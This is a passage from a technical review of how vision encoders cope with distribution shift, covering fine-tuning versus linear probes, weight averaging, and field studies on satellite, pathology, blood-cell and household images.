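| CIFAR-10.1, a close remake of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| STL, after training on CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Living-17, new kinds of familiar animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
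| Entity-30, new kinds of familiar things | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| DomainNet, other styles after training on sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of Africa and Europe, after North America | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

On average, fine-tuning scored about two points higher than the probe on ordinary images and about seven points lower under shift. Most of that loss came from three of the ten shifts, where fine-tuning trailed by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven, it trailed by only about one point on average. It beat the probe on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two sets built to resemble the original datasets, as the theory predicts for small shifts.

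The experiments also supported the other condition. With a weaker encoder, about ten points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 71% on Living-17's shifted images and the linear probe scored 66%. Fine-tuning with early stopping averaged 61.3%, below the probe's 67.1%, even when the team used the shifted test labels to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, probably because new kinds of bear share most of their visual features with familiar ones. Training the head before fine-tuning cut both movements to about 0.001. This approach matched or beat the accuracy of both alternatives on nearly every shift, though it did slightly worse on Entity-30,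 and it required almost no extra computation.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a different remedy, WiSE-FT. The user fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages its weights with those of the original:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁.

Here θ₀ denotes the weights of the zero-shot model, including the classifier made from text descriptions, and θ₁ denotes the weights after fine-tuning. Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The table gives accuracy for the CLIP model described above.

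| Test images | Zero-shot | Only the classifier trained | Whole model fine-tuned | Whole model, averaged (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
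| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beats both of the models it averages on all six test sets, and it needs no more computation at inference than either of them.

The success of weight averaging is surprising because averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a network that performs no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, for reasons that are still unclear. The case where only the classifier changes is easier to explain. Scores are then linear in the weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned classifier was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot one was more confident under shift. When the two disagree, the averaged model's prediction therefore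 tends to match that of the model better suited to the data.

On six further shifts, averaging with α = 0.5 raised accuracy on the shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 points over fine-tuning and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The largest gains were on video frames. Averaging even helped on satellite and wildlife images, where the zero-shot model scored below 30%.

In the same experiments, two learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but accuracies on shifted images up to 8 points apart. Most people tune the learning rate on ordinary validation images, so they cannot tell which model is less robust. Averaging makes the choice of learning rate matter less, but the user still has to choose α without shifted images to test it on. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default.

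The method has since spread beyond vision, for example in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). In vision, newer encoders exceed the 2021 figures without fine-tuning. The 2025 DINOv3 linear probe averages 81.9% on the same five shifts, five points higher than the averaged CLIP model, and is also more accurate on ImageNet. DINOv3 is a far larger network, so this comparison doesn't test the remedies, but keeping an encoder frozen now sacrifices less ordinary accuracy than it did in 2021.

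### Fine-tuning with the original loss

Standard fine-tuning replaces CLIP's training objective with an ordinary classification loss. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept the original one. They turned each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and continued to train both encoders to match images with captions. Over seven shifted test sets, this averaged 4.2 points more than standard fine-tuning and over one point more than training the head first. Ordinary accuracy rose too. Adding weight averaging to both methods left it about two points ahead of WiSE-FT under shift. (These averages mix plain accuracy with other scores, such as accuracy in the worst region for satellite images.)

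It is unclear why the original contrastive loss works better. Updating the text encoder with a classification loss did not give the same gain. The contrastive loss also has an apparent flaw, because if a batch contains two images of dogs, it treats the image of one and the caption of the other as a mismatched pair, even though the caption fits. Correcting this flaw lowered accuracy.

### With few labelled images

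The experiments above mostly used large labelled sets. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) tested whether the remedies also work with smaller ones. They used 1 to 13 images per class on ImageNet, about 1,400 to 26,000 images from wildlife cameras, and 3,000 to 30,000 images of tissue that might contain a tumour. The table shows accuracy on shifted images for encoders of the same size, averaged over the training-set sizes.

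| | ImageNet shifts | New wildlife cameras | Tissue from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4% | 16.8% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, new classifier on frozen features | 27.5% | 19.1% | 77.3% |
| DINO, pretrained on ImageNet, new classifier | 22.0% | 19.8% | 84.3% |

On ImageNet, CLIP zero-shot did far better than methods that used the few labels. On two-class tissue images, zero-shot CLIP was close to chance, and a self-supervised encoder pretrained on ImageNet alone did best. Pretraining set size was therefore a poor guide to which encoder would work on specialised images.

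Singh and colleagues counted a remedy as successful if it had positive effective robustness and was more accurate than a reference encoder on the shifted images. Most remedies succeeded on ImageNet with few labels, but they were much less reliable elsewhere. On wildlife images, only WiSE-FT with CLIP succeeded at every training size. With the full training set of about 130,000 images, it beat the reference by 4.8 points, while training CLIP's head first and then fine-tuning scored 6.1 points below the reference.

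On tissue images, training the head first beat the reference by 11.3 points with all the data but did not beat it with 15,000 images. WiSE-FT with CLIP beat the reference at every dataset size, but only with α set to 1, which in the formula above gives the fine-tuned model with no averaging, so this result is not evidence that averaging helps. It makes sense that mixing in the weights of a model that performs at chance would not help.

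### A slightly stronger shift

Linear probes did well in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but frozen features can fail too. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) varies the strength of a shift in small steps, which most natural test sets do not allow. One of its tests adds noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps.

They first trained small networks from scratch on clean and very slightly noisy digits, and picked those that did best at step 4. With standard training, these averaged 77.8% accuracy at step 4, 47.7% at step 5 and 26.5% at step 6. The best ResNet-50s fell later but just as steeply, from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8%. A test at one strength can therefore miss a sharp drop in accuracy at a slightly higher strength. Training on a strong shift does not always protect against milder ones. Training on strong noise did protect against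 milder noise, but networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained only on upright ones.

The team then trained linear probes on CLIP's frozen features. On clean digits, CLIP's ResNet-50 did as well as one trained from scratch, but at the first step of noise it lost over 40 points more than the other model. Pretrained encoders did slightly worse on mildly rotated digits and much better on strongly rotated ones. Li, Hong and colleagues suspect that the kind of noise added to the digits is rare in CLIP's training images. Noisy pictures were easy to find in the LAION search described in the previous section, but noisy handwritten digits may still be rare.

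They also report that encoders pretrained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP on noisy and low-resolution pictures of 15 kinds of bird. This comparison favours the ImageNet encoders, because the birds come from ImageNet classes. All these tests used probes, so they do not show how the head-first method or WiSE-FT would have performed.

### The head and the features

Adding slightly noisy digits to the probe's training set made some of the frozen encoders much more robust. Only the head had changed, so the features must still have contained usable information about the digit. The head trained on clean images had relied on the wrong parts of the features.

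*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) separates the two possible causes by training a second head on labelled images from the shifted set. In the most extreme test, each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. During training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane, so either half gives the answer. In the shifted set the pairs are random, and the task is to name the vehicle, for which guessing would score 50%.

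| How the encoder learned | Head trained on ordinary images | Head trained on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| From class labels | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| By reconstructing images (autoencoders) | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-supervised, from altered views | 51.3% | 86.1% |

With the usual head, all three encoders look equally useless. A new head shows that two of them kept the information about the vehicle, while the encoder trained on labels had almost none that a linear classifier could use. That encoder didn't need to learn about cars and planes, because the digit was easier to learn and predicted the same label. Such a perfect correlation is rare in practice, and these encoders learned only from the task's own images, unlike CLIP or DINOv3. However, Shi, Torr and colleagues also found that a new head helped on realistic data, and that encoders trained without labels did better than those trained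 with them on tumour and satellite images with artificial correlations added.

Accuracy with a retrained head measures what the features contain, which is different from the accuracy a user would get without labelled images from the new setting. Test-time adaptation is meant to provide some of the same benefit without labels, by adjusting the network on the unlabelled images it receives in use, often to make its predictions more confident. This risks making the network more confident in its mistakes. The experiment by Baek and colleagues with printed pictures also used confidence as a guide, but adjusted the camera rather than the network.

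### Choosing an earlier layer

If the last layer responds badly to a shift, an earlier one may do better. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* covers the small network described in the first section and 15 released vision encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. It reports probes at each layer and at eight points inside each layer.

To study a true shift, the researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As these corruptions became more severe, the best point to probe moved earlier in the network, and its gain over the usual last-layer output grew. A plausible reason is that the last layers specialise in the kinds of image common in pretraining. The gains were smaller for encoders with more pretraining, though these encoders also differed in other ways.

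Users cannot count on these gains, because finding the best point requires labelled test results. The last layer was still the best more often than any other across the study's 18 datasets. One fixed rule is to probe a wider set of features within the last layer, just after the activation function. This was more accurate than probing the usual output in 64% of 270 comparisons and recovered about 42% of the possible gain on average. For mid-sized encoders, the average improvement ranged from 2.3 points for an older model trained on labels to 0.4 for DINOv3. Fine-tuning also reduces the need to search. After the small network was fine-tuned on the new data, accuracy rose steadily from the earlier layers to the last.

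### What pretraining cannot repair

All these remedies try to preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that this helps when a model must extrapolate to something absent from the task's training images, such as night scenes after training on daylight, but not when the model fails because those images are biased. For example, if 90% of cats appear indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, a classifier can learn to rely on the setting. It will then fail when the proportions reverse, even though each combination was in the training set.

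Their theoretical case is a single linear layer trained by logistic regression, with training inputs that occupy only some of the possible directions. Gradient descent from starting weights w₀ then ends at

final weights = w_train + (the part of w₀ at right angles to the training inputs),

where w_train depends only on the training data. The reason is the same as in Kumar and colleagues' model, because each step adds a combination of training inputs. Along the training directions there is a single best solution, and the starting point makes no difference to it. Along all other directions, the pretrained weights survive. Pretraining can therefore change how the model extrapolates, but it cannot remove a bias that the training data support. With the second layer in Kumar and colleagues' model, the pretrained part survives too, but the altered head then scales it wrongly.

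To test the idea on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues modified ImageNet in four ways. Two required models to extrapolate, either to a colour tint absent from training or to upside-down pictures. Of the two that didn't, one gave the training pictures tints that correlated with their class and then broke that link in the test set, and the other changed how common each class was. Fine-tuned CLIP models and transformers pretrained on labelled images had substantial effective robustness when they had to extrapolate, and almost none otherwise. This was true even when the team trained the head first, so this remedy for distorted features does not also remove bias.

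The results on natural shifts were less clear. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.8 points, though some models did far better on sketches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used a classifier to split each shifted set into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped more with the second group, as predicted, but on ImageNetV2 it helped with neither. They suggest that the ImageNetV2 photographs are simply harder, which is consistent with what Recht and colleagues concluded, but it means that failures cannot all be sorted into extrapolation and bias.

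The theory is also stricter than the practical conclusion, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues present as a rule of thumb. A deep network can fit the same training images in many ways, so its starting point could affect which bias it learns.

The rule suggests putting effort into the task's own data. In a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women and only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier for hair colour can do well by relying on gender. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole set gave little robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. Fine-tuning it on just 64 images, all of women, gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Each portrait in this small set appeared once with its own hair colour and once with an edited one. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits also avoided the bias, but they were much less accurate,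 even with many more examples. They also transferred less well to men, so the pretrained features helped with that transfer.

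## Evidence from hospitals, satellites, camera traps and homes around the world

Some shifts arise in ordinary use, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a mapping agency moves to a new region. Studies of such field data measure performance losses that users would experience, and researchers don't have to choose how strong the shift should be. As with other natural shifts, though, the cause of a loss is hard to identify.

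### New wildlife cameras and a new hospital

Many of these studies followed the design of *WILDS* (2021), a collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues. Its test images come from sources, such as cameras or hospitals, that are left out of the training data entirely, whereas an ordinary test set holds out random images. Singh and colleagues took the wildlife and tumour images for their tests with few labels from two of the *WILDS* datasets.

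The wildlife set, iWildCam, has about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and the task is to name the species. Networks train on photographs from 243 of the cameras. One test set has pictures from the same cameras on other days, and another has pictures from 48 cameras not used in training. The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of images given that label that belong to the class) and its recall (the share of the class's images that the network labels correctly). A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 47.0% on the familiar cameras and 31.0% on the new ones.

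In the tumour set, Camelyon17, networks classify whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains cancer. They train on slides from three hospitals, and the final test uses slides from another. A network without pretraining scored 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. Guessing would score 50%, so the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

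Unfamiliarity may explain only part of each gap. The test hospital's slides could be harder to read, as the ImageNetV2 photographs probably were, and new cameras record a different mix of species. One can separate these effects from unfamiliarity by training a second network on images from the new source and testing both networks on the same images. This requires labelled images from the new source, which are often unavailable.

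People often choose an encoder by its ImageNet accuracy, so it matters whether that accuracy carries over to practical tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks on six datasets, including wildlife photographs, satellite images and pictures of skin lesions. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%, but the more accurate networks were not consistently better on several of the datasets. On some tasks, data augmentation helped where a better architecture did not. The study tests transfer to new tasks more than shift within a task, but its results are a reason not to rank encoders by ImageNet accuracy alone.

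### Satellite images

Several groups have pretrained encoders on satellite images, which often include infrared bands that ordinary cameras do not record. These encoders might work better on images from new regions and sensors than encoders trained on everyday photographs.

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight specialist encoders on 11 tasks. Each task pairs a dataset that resembles the training images with one that differs from them. The pairs cover five kinds of shift, including new time periods, places, scales and sensors. For comparison, the study tested general vision encoders and networks with ordinary supervised training.

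The specialist encoders did around 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning. The first abstract of *EarthShift*, from May 2026, put the average loss at 15–20%. Neither wording makes clear whether the loss is in percentage points or relative to the original score. With a 20% loss, a model scoring 80% would fall to 60% if the loss is in percentage points, or to 64% if it is relative.

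The specialist encoders were about as robust as the general encoders and the supervised networks. No model was best throughout, and after full fine-tuning each of the top three came first on only one or two of the five kinds of shift. These results concern how much performance the models lose, so a specialist encoder may still be the most accurate choice for a given task. *EarthShift* is more informative about causes than a single held-out hospital because it sorts the shifts by kind. However, two datasets from different sources can also differ in how people labelled them, and no encoder could make up for that.

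*MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) has five tasks, which are to estimate plant biomass, three soil properties, and which of 100 mammal species occur in an area. The training images come from every continent except Africa, which is the shifted test set because field measurements from there are often scarce. Pretraining tended to help when labels were few, but all seven pretrained models tested still generalised poorly to Africa. Adding other kinds of input, such as radar and climate data, sometimes widened the gap between performance in Africa and elsewhere. Both the appearance of the land and the distribution of correct answers differ in Africa.

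Pretraining helped in a study of aerial scenes from different parts of the world. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* compares ordinary training with methods designed for unfamiliar regions. It reports that these methods performed weakly, and that ordinary training starting from CLIP beat even recent ones.

#### Crop maps in four American states

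A crop map assigns a crop or type of land to every pixel. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026) fine-tuned three specialist encoders to make such maps in Iowa, North Carolina, California and Minnesota. In each state they chose three separate regions of 800 to 1,300 km², one each for training, choosing settings and testing. The Sentinel-2 satellites took the images at three points in the 2024 growing season.

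The score for a crop is its intersection over union, the area that both the map and the labels assign to the crop divided by the area that either assigns to it. The table gives the average over crops.

| Test region in | Prithvi | SpectralGPT | SatMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 12.0% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| North Carolina | 2.6% | 26.0% | not tested |
| California | 0.0% | 7.5% | not tested |
| Minnesota | 3.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% |

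The encoders' crop maps would be of little use for planning food supplies, because they mostly showed the common crops and missed rarer ones such as winter wheat. Average scores that also count forest, water and other land cover understate the problem. By that measure, SpectralGPT scored 44.2% in North Carolina.

Shang and colleagues conclude that all three encoders degrade sharply in a new region, but they did not measure the drop, because they did not test on other land within the training regions. Some of the low scores may therefore come from a difficult task or poor fine-tuning. The encoders also had different output layers, and two of the three needed modified input layers to accept the images. Each result comes from a single run, and the team is still checking SatMAE's surprising gap between Iowa and Minnesota.

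A second task was to find the pixels whose crop or land type had changed since 2023. All three encoders did best in Minnesota (F1 scores of 68% to 86%) and worst in California (19% to 27%). Shang and colleagues put this down to the region, but F1 also depends on how much land changed. If a share p of the pixels changed, a map that marks every pixel as changed gets

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

That is 86% if three quarters of the pixels changed and 18% if a tenth did. Farmers in the Midwest commonly alternate corn and soybeans, so a model may score high there with little skill.

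Fine-tuning on labeled data from the new region can restore much of the lost accuracy, according to *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026).

#### Confidence under shift

A user who cannot check a map on the ground may want to rely on the model's stated confidence. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the images for which it reports 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

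ECE = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

If a model reports 90% confidence on every image and is right on 60%, its ECE is 0.30.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test the accuracy and calibration of 16 frozen encoders on satellite and aerial images, to which they added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean images, the specialist and general encoders were nearly equal, with accuracies of 84.7% and 83.9% and expected calibration errors of 0.034 and 0.038. At the middle of five cloud strengths, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every model became overconfident.

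The specialists became more overconfident than the general encoders. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, average expected calibration error under medium cloud was 0.44 for specialists and 0.25 for general encoders. Adjusting the confidence on clean images beforehand did not fix this. Setting aside the least confident predictions helped little, because many wrong predictions were confident.

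The specialists' features had also changed less under the simulated damage, but lost just as much information about the task. This limits the usefulness of Liu and colleagues' warning sign, which is how far embeddings move under everyday edits. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues used another measure to compare how far different encoders' features move, but such comparisons can be misleading.

#### Unreliable rankings

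Published scores are a poor guide to which satellite encoder is best. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, collected results from 152 papers. In 252 cases, at least two papers scored the same model on the same test with nominally the same method. The scores agreed closely in most cases, but differed by at least 5 points in 47 and by at least 10 in 18. One encoder scored 30.1% in one paper and 62.2% in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations.

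Running every model with the same code removes such discrepancies, but the best models can still be hard to rank. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 specialist and general encoders in *geo-eval-harness*. When they compared two of the ten best classifiers on one dataset, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped 73% of the time.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and then scan. Each laboratory's chemicals, methods and scanner give its slides a slightly different look unrelated to the disease.

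de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined whether ten public pathology encoders record this look. They took 2,000 small patches from slides of five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches with the most similar features to each one. Their robustness index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

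with both counts summed over all the patches. If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, that patch alone would give R = 0.75.

Virchow2 was the only encoder to score above 1, at 1.2. The table lists four others and how accurately a simple linear classifier could predict the centre and the cancer type from their features.

| Encoder | Robustness index | Medical centre | Cancer type |
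|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |

For all four encoders, the features predict which centre a patch came from more reliably than which cancer the patient had. The index has to be read together with accuracy, because an encoder with random features would also score about 1 given this dataset's mix of cancer types and centres.

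Features can encode which centre a patch came from without a classifier using that information, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. They checked which neighbours had led to each wrong answer. For the two cancer types with slides from all five centres, about 20% of these misleading neighbours would be expected to come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did, so the centre signature causes errors, at least for this kind of classifier.

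Later the same year, a larger study, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all 20 encoders it tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, a slide's hospital could be predicted from the encoders' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

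PathoROB uses a revised index that cannot exceed 1, so its scores are not comparable with those above. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives their range as 0.463 to 0.877 and reports a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of pretraining data. Larger collections also tend to cover more hospitals, so the correlation does not show that quantity itself is responsible. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* compares 19 pathology encoders by training classifiers on one public archive and testing them on patients from elsewhere. Its findings suggest that the diversity of pretraining data matters more than the volume. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CLIP, though the same difficulty applies here, because finished encoders differ in many ways.

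The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), reports that more robust encoders, pretraining with text, and corrections applied afterwards reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. Developers have begun trying to score well on the benchmark. Aignostics, a company that helped create PathoROB, reports in *Atlas 2* (2026) that its own new encoders are the most robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reports that further training raised the robustness index of a range of encoders to about 0.9, with little loss of information about the tissue. A high index means that features depend less on the hospital, but a classifier can still fail at a new hospital for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients.

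### Blood cells and chest X-rays

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen encoders on photographs of five types of white blood cell. They trained linear probes on the Acevedo dataset and applied them unchanged to three others from different laboratories and microscopes. One of the three, Raabin, includes smartphone photographs. The table gives macro-F1 for six of the encoders and for a small network without pretraining.

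| Encoder (pretraining images) | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino (blood cells) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 70.4% | 45.0% |
| DinoBloom-L (blood cells) | 99.7% | 64.8% | 55.2% | 38.5% |
| Lunit-DINO (tissue) | 99.5% | 40.9% | 60.9% | 28.8% |
| Phikon (tissue) | 99.5% | 44.8% | 41.0% | 26.5% |
| DINOv2-B (general) | 99.1% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 44.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (general) | 98.6% | 55.7% | 56.8% | 29.0% |
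| ResNet-18 (none) | 90.8% | 58.4% | 25.5% | 9.6% |

All 15 encoders scored at least 98% on Acevedo but lost between 29% and 75% of their score on other datasets. The Acevedo scores may be slightly inflated, because the datasets lack consistent patient records and the same patient's cells could appear in both training and test images.

The ranking of encoders also changed. DinoBloom-L came first on Acevedo but tenth on MLL23, partly because the study used smaller images than the encoder was designed for. DINOv2-B, a general encoder, did better on MLL23. Its probe correctly identified 82% of lymphocytes, while DinoBloom-L's identified fewer than 20% and misclassified most of the rest as neutrophils. Sharma and Tapadiva repeated the test with each dataset in turn as the training set. In 8 of the 12 pairings, the best encoder on the training dataset was not the best on the other.

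Pretraining clearly helped on two of the three new datasets, MLL23 and Raabin, where every pretrained encoder beat the network without pretraining, usually by a wide margin. On the third, Matek, the network without pretraining beat ten of the 15 encoders.

DinoBloom's probes failed on many images from the new laboratories, even though its pretraining data included every dataset except Acevedo. The probes had been trained only on Acevedo, so they may have relied on features that work only there. Sharma and Tapadiva could not measure how much pretraining on the new laboratories' images helped, because Acevedo, the only dataset left out of pretraining, was also an easier one.

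Confidence also became misleading, with average ECE rising from 0.004 on Acevedo to 0.35 on the other datasets. Adjusting confidence using Acevedo images reduced ECE only to 0.32, while using labels from the new laboratory reduced it to 0.07.

Without labels, one can try to correct the features by subtracting their average over the new laboratory's images and rescaling them. This worked when the five cell types were equally common, but lowered macro-F1 by about 7 points with realistic proportions. Neutrophils dominate in real blood, so the average mostly describes them, and subtracting it moves them to the point that represents a typical mixture of cells for the probe. Sharma and Tapadiva instead averaged the features within each predicted cell type, then averaged the types with equal weight. This raised average macro-F1 in all 18 tested combinations of dataset and cell proportions, by about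 6 points overall, though it lowered the score for some encoders.

There is less evidence from chest X-rays. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained classifiers on X-rays from one American collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, and tested them on another, CheXpert. Every classifier was a ResNet-18, a small network, trained from one of two starting points. The score is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

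| Pretraining | Linear probe | Partial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with labels | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays without labels | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Pretraining on X-rays did better, but the rows differ in both images and training method, so either could be responsible. Bouaziz and colleagues report single figures with no measure of variability and do not claim statistical significance. The table also has no scores on new images from the first collection, so it does not show how much the shift reduced accuracy. Differences between patients may matter as much as differences between machines. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (2026), a study of patients of the US veterans' health service, found that demographic factors also had a significant effect.

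### Household objects around the world

Everyday objects and the homes around them look different from place to place. In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 100 vision models on DollarStreet and GeoDE, two collections of household objects photographed around the world. They compared progress on these photographs with progress on the usual ImageNet tests, such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

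Improvements in ImageNet accuracy brought up to 2.5 times as much progress on the usual tests as on the household photographs. All the models had large accuracy gaps between regions, and even CLIP models had gaps of 7 to 20 points. The gaps were more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. A gap can widen even when accuracy rises in every region. For example, if a model improves from 40% to 80% in one region and from 35% to 65% in another, the gap grows from 5 points to 15.

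Retraining only the last layer on a more representative set of photographs reduced the gaps by more than two thirds in early experiments. So the features already contained much of the information needed to recognise the objects, as in Shi, Torr and colleagues' tests with a second head. Retraining requires labelled photographs from the regions concerned, and it does not show why the original models failed. Objects, lighting, rooms, cameras and the names people use for things can all differ between regions.

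### Separating the possible causes

The way researchers assemble a medical dataset can create a shortcut. In *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (2026), the training images of one leukaemia subtype all came from one dataset and those of the other subtype from another, so a classifier could tell the subtypes apart by the image background. On a random split, a probe on a general encoder scored 100%. On datasets held out from training, the three encoders tested never found more than 4% of the cells of one subtype, acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, even after the researchers gave much more weight to similar stored examples. Most of this loss probably comes from how the training set was assembled rather than from differences between microscopes.

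To test whether stain colour was causing errors, Sharma and Tapadiva altered it digitally in blood-cell images. DinoBloom's results hardly changed, although it did badly on real images from another microscope. They were able to measure a shift in the average value of each feature. This explains why correcting the averages helped, but not which part of the laboratory process caused the shift.

A better test changes one step of the real process and keeps the tissue the same. Kömen and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers stained and scanned the same slides in different ways and found substantial changes in the features. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used controlled staining and scanning to test seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours, a rare and varied group of cancers. Several pathology encoders, including UNI-v2 and Virchow, held up well, particularly when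 the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Colour and scanner differences may therefore be among the easier parts of a hospital shift to fix. These experiments do not cover differences in patients or in how hospitals take and prepare tissue, which also arise when a classifier is used at a new hospital.

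## Training on rendered and procedural images

Retraining on labelled images from a new place often restores lost accuracy, but people have to make the labels. A graphics engine can automatically label the images it renders, because it records which object covers each pixel and how far away that object is.

Rendered images save the most labelling time in semantic segmentation, where every pixel needs a class such as road, car or pedestrian. *Playing for Data* (Richter et al., 2016) labelled 24,966 frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V in an average of 7 seconds each. Labelling took about 90 minutes per image for Cityscapes, a standard set of photographs of real streets. At the Cityscapes rate, the game frames would have taken more than four years of round-the-clock work.

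These labels took little work, but they did take some, because outsiders can't access the game's internal records. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes how the team placed a program between the game and the operating system to intercept the drawing commands. The same shapes, textures and shading programs recur from frame to frame, so a label given to one combination carries over to others. In *Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset* (2018), people labelled the game's textures once, and the software could then label any number of new frames. Researchers who control the engine themselves don't need this manual labelling.

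However, rendered images differ from photographs. Their surfaces are often too clean, their lighting is simplified, and they reuse a limited set of cars and buildings. A network can learn to rely on any of these regularities, so it will probably lose some accuracy on real photographs.

### A bound on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large the loss can be. For a classifier h that chooses between two classes,

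target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ.

Here the source is the game and the target is the real street. Suppose the task is to decide whether a small patch of an image shows road.

- **Source error** is the share of game patches that h gets wrong, say 4%.
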